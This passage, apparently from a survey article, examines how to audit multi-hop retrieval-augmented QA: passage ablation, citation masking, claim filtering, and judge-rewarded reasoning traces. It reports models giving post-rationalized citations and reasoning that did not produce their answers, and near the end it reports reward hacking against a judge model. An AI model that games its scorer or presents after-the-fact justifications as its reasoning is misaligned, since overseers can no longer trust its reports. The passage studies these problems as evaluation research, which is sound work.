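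A test on pairs of passages is more informative about hops. If a question needs two passages, removing either one should lower F1 as much as removing both. On 51 HotpotQA questions, removing one supporting passage lowered F1 by about 0.2 on average, while removing both lowered it by 0.49. For many of these questions, the model must have been able to answer without one of the passages, either through a shortcut or because it had already learned the missing fact.

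In 7 of the 51 cases, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the model fail. An auditor who deleted one passage at a time would wrongly conclude that the model had used neither.

### Cited and uncited evidence

*DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the control that CUE-R lacks, in a system designed for long documents with tables and figures. The system finds the relevant pages and divides them into blocks, such as paragraphs or charts. It then writes a graph that connects the cited blocks to intermediate conclusions and a final answer. In one example, it combines information about a group of people on page 8 with a Wi-Fi promotion on page 13.

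Xiang and colleagues masked the blocks that the graph cited and reran the question. As a control, they masked the same number of uncited blocks. The answer changed in 264 of 319 cases (82.8%) when cited blocks were masked, and in 30 of 313 (9.6%) when uncited ones were. This large difference is good evidence that the cited blocks affected those answers.

Xiang and colleagues measured the 82.8% only on questions that had an answer in the document and that DocTrace had answered correctly. The figure therefore excludes wrong answers, which a reviewer would most want to know about. Including them could change the result. Suppose a system gets 50 of 100 questions right, and it relied on its cited evidence for 45 of the correct answers but only 10 of the wrong ones. A test restricted to correct answers would give 90%, while a test of all answers would give 55%.

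Selection can also push the figure down. A correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to match something in the model's weights, so the model may still give it when the evidence is masked. The direction of the bias depends on the system, and an auditor should report results for correct and incorrect answers separately. In a related test, DocTrace produced usable evidence for 813 answerable questions, and the masking experiment covered about two fifths as many.

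Some of the changed answers may be refusals, because DocTrace's training included 2,718 examples where the relevant detail was missing and the right response was to refuse. In a CUE-R example, the answer for a county's population changed from 9,984 to "Unknown". A refusal shows only that the model needed something in the passage, so replacing 9,984 in the passage with another number would be a more specific test.

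Masking also doesn't test the connections in the graph. DocTrace could take its answer directly from the blocks without using the intermediate conclusions it wrote down. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show whether the model follows the graph internally. To test a connection, an auditor would have to change an intermediate conclusion while leaving the documents unchanged.

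### Citations that support an answer without producing it

Walters and colleagues call a citation unfaithful if the cited page contradicts the answer. Of the citations the models gave for outdated answers, 27 of 33 were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. A reviewer who opens the cited page would therefore catch most of the outdated answers that cite a source.

Wallat and colleagues also require the document to have helped cause the answer, so the 688 citations that passed could still include post-rationalized ones. Walters and colleagues note that the earlier work found that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized. That work tested only one open model, using deliberately altered documents, but its result shows how far the two standards can differ.

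Checking every claim against the retrieved text is a more thorough version of the reviewer's test. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) split answers from two small models into individual claims and had the same models judge whether each was supported. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the models judged every claim supported in only 55.6% to 76.0% of responses. The study used just 60 questions per dataset, and in two of the three datasets, most questions don't need several hops.

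They then tried to remove unsupported claims automatically. Write x for the question, c for a claim and d for a retrieved document. The filter gives each claim the score

R(c) = max over d of sim(x, d) · sim(c, d)

where sim measures the similarity between two vectors. A claim scores highly if some document resembles both it and the question. The filter removes claims below a threshold, which Rehman and Yeh set with a separate group of questions so that about 95% of responses would contain no unsupported claim.

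The filter met this target, with 95.8% to 97.2% of responses passing, but mostly by deleting text. It kept between 4.4% and 31.1% of the claims, and an empty response counted as a pass. In one combination, only 9.7% of responses had any text left. Since between 2.8% and 4.2% of all responses still contained an unsupported claim, roughly 30% to 40% of that combination's responses with text must have contained one, which is hardly better than without the filter.

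Similarity between a claim and a document is a weak test of whether the document supports the claim. The claims "Garcia was born in 1942" and "Garcia was born in 1952" would probably have very similar scores when compared with the same document.

### Does the written reasoning connect the steps?

The model's written reasoning is supposed to connect the searches to the answer. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen et al., 2024) checked such reasoning against paths in a knowledge graph and found that models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Those models are now old, but more recent search agents have a similar problem.

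Zhou and colleagues examined three connections in the logs of search agents. They asked whether each search followed from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search used the retrieved text, and whether the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning. A language model judged the first two, and a text match decided the third. These are the percentages for HotpotQA:

| System | Correct answers | Search follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Answer appears in reasoning |
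|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The four systems were about equally accurate, but the quality of their logs varied widely. The main difference between the two versions of Search-R1 is that one was also rewarded for producing the right format. That version often started its next search without discussing the text it had just retrieved. It also tended to keep searching until it reached the limit and had to answer, so its last piece of reasoning rarely contained the answer.

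A low score doesn't prove that a model ignored the retrieved text, because the model can use a passage without writing about it. If a passage names Garcia and the next query asks for his birth year, the passage may well have supplied the name. The log then fails as an audit trail because it is incomplete. A high score doesn't prove that the model used the text either, because it can discuss a passage at length and still take its answer from its weights.

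The result also depends on the measure. For Search-R1, the final answer appeared in the last piece of reasoning 77.4% of the time, but a model that tests whether one text logically implies another accepted the answer only 46.1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues think this second test is too strict for short answers.

### Rewarding traces that a judge approves

If training on correct answers produces poor traces, developers can reward good traces as well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, did this with a method called CRAFT. The model receives a question and a fixed set of documents, and writes a plan, a list of the documents it will use, its reasoning and an answer. It earns rewards for the right format, the right documents and the right answer. A judge model adds a fourth reward, which is the average of four checks:

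- The reasoning follows the plan.
- It cites only the listed documents.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.
- The cited documents support the claims.

The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters. "Approved" is the percentage of traces that the judge considered consistent overall.

| | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: approved | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: approved | 2Wiki: correct | 2Wiki: approved |
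|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.8 | 58.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 76.9 |
| Trained without the judge | 51.5 | 82.0 | 62.5 | 94.8 | 76.5 | 94.7 |
| Trained with the judge | 53.1 | 83.9 | 64.1 | 96.3 | 78.2 | 96.8 |

Training improved both accuracy and approval, so rewarding better-looking traces didn't reduce accuracy. But the judge's reward added at most about two points to any result. Nearly all of the improvement came from the other rewards, two of which require the correct answers and a list of the right documents. An organisation without such labels for its own questions couldn't expect the same gains.

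The approval scores also depend on how much the judge has to check, so a less detailed trace can look more faithful. Before training, the judge approved 76.5% of MuSiQue traces that contained only reasoning and an answer, compared with 58.5% of those that also had a plan and a list of documents.

The same judge model supplied the training reward and the test scores, which could favour the trained model. To check the judge, two people reviewed 500 traces from the trained model and agreed with it on 93.0% of its checks. This suggests that the judge applies the criteria much as a person would. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility. Liu and colleagues say they use "faithfulness" to mean consistency and support from the documents, and they don't claim that the trace reveals the model's internal causes.

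A trace written to justify an answer after the fact can pass all four of CRAFT's checks and get the same reward as one that led to the answer, so the training does not favor the genuine one. It could even make a model better at writing convincing justifications.

Some evidence suggests that writing the steps often helps the model answer correctly. A version that learned to give only the answer scored 60.3% on 2Wiki, compared with 78.2% for the full version. The difference was much smaller on MuSiQue, at 50.0% against 53.1%. These results compare separately trained models, so they can't show which step a particular answer depended on.

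Zhou and colleagues applied a similar idea to Search-R1 with a method called VERITAS. They rewarded correct answers and added small bonuses when the reasoning used the retrieved text and when the final answer appeared in the reasoning. The version with only the bonus for using retrieved text raised average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 43.1% to 44.7%. The share of reasoning that passed the check on retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%.

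The improvement was smaller on multi-hop questions, where auditing matters most. The average score for using retrieved text rose by about 12 points on three sets of mostly single-fact questions, but by about 6 on the four multi-hop sets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%. The same model again supplied the training reward and scored these traces. The bonus for mentioning the answer is even easier to get without better reasoning, since the model only has to write "1942" before giving it as the answer.

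The timing of the bonus also mattered. VERITAS normally trains on correct answers alone at first, then introduces the bonus. When Zhou and colleagues used the bonus from the start, the score for using retrieved text rose to 76.6%, compared with 69.7% for the normal version, but accuracy was lower, at 43.3%. They interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores from the scoring model without doing the task better. Another possibility is that the higher-scoring version did rely more on the retrieved text, including misleading text. To test which explanation is right, researchers would have to change facts in the passages and compare how often each version's answers changed to match.
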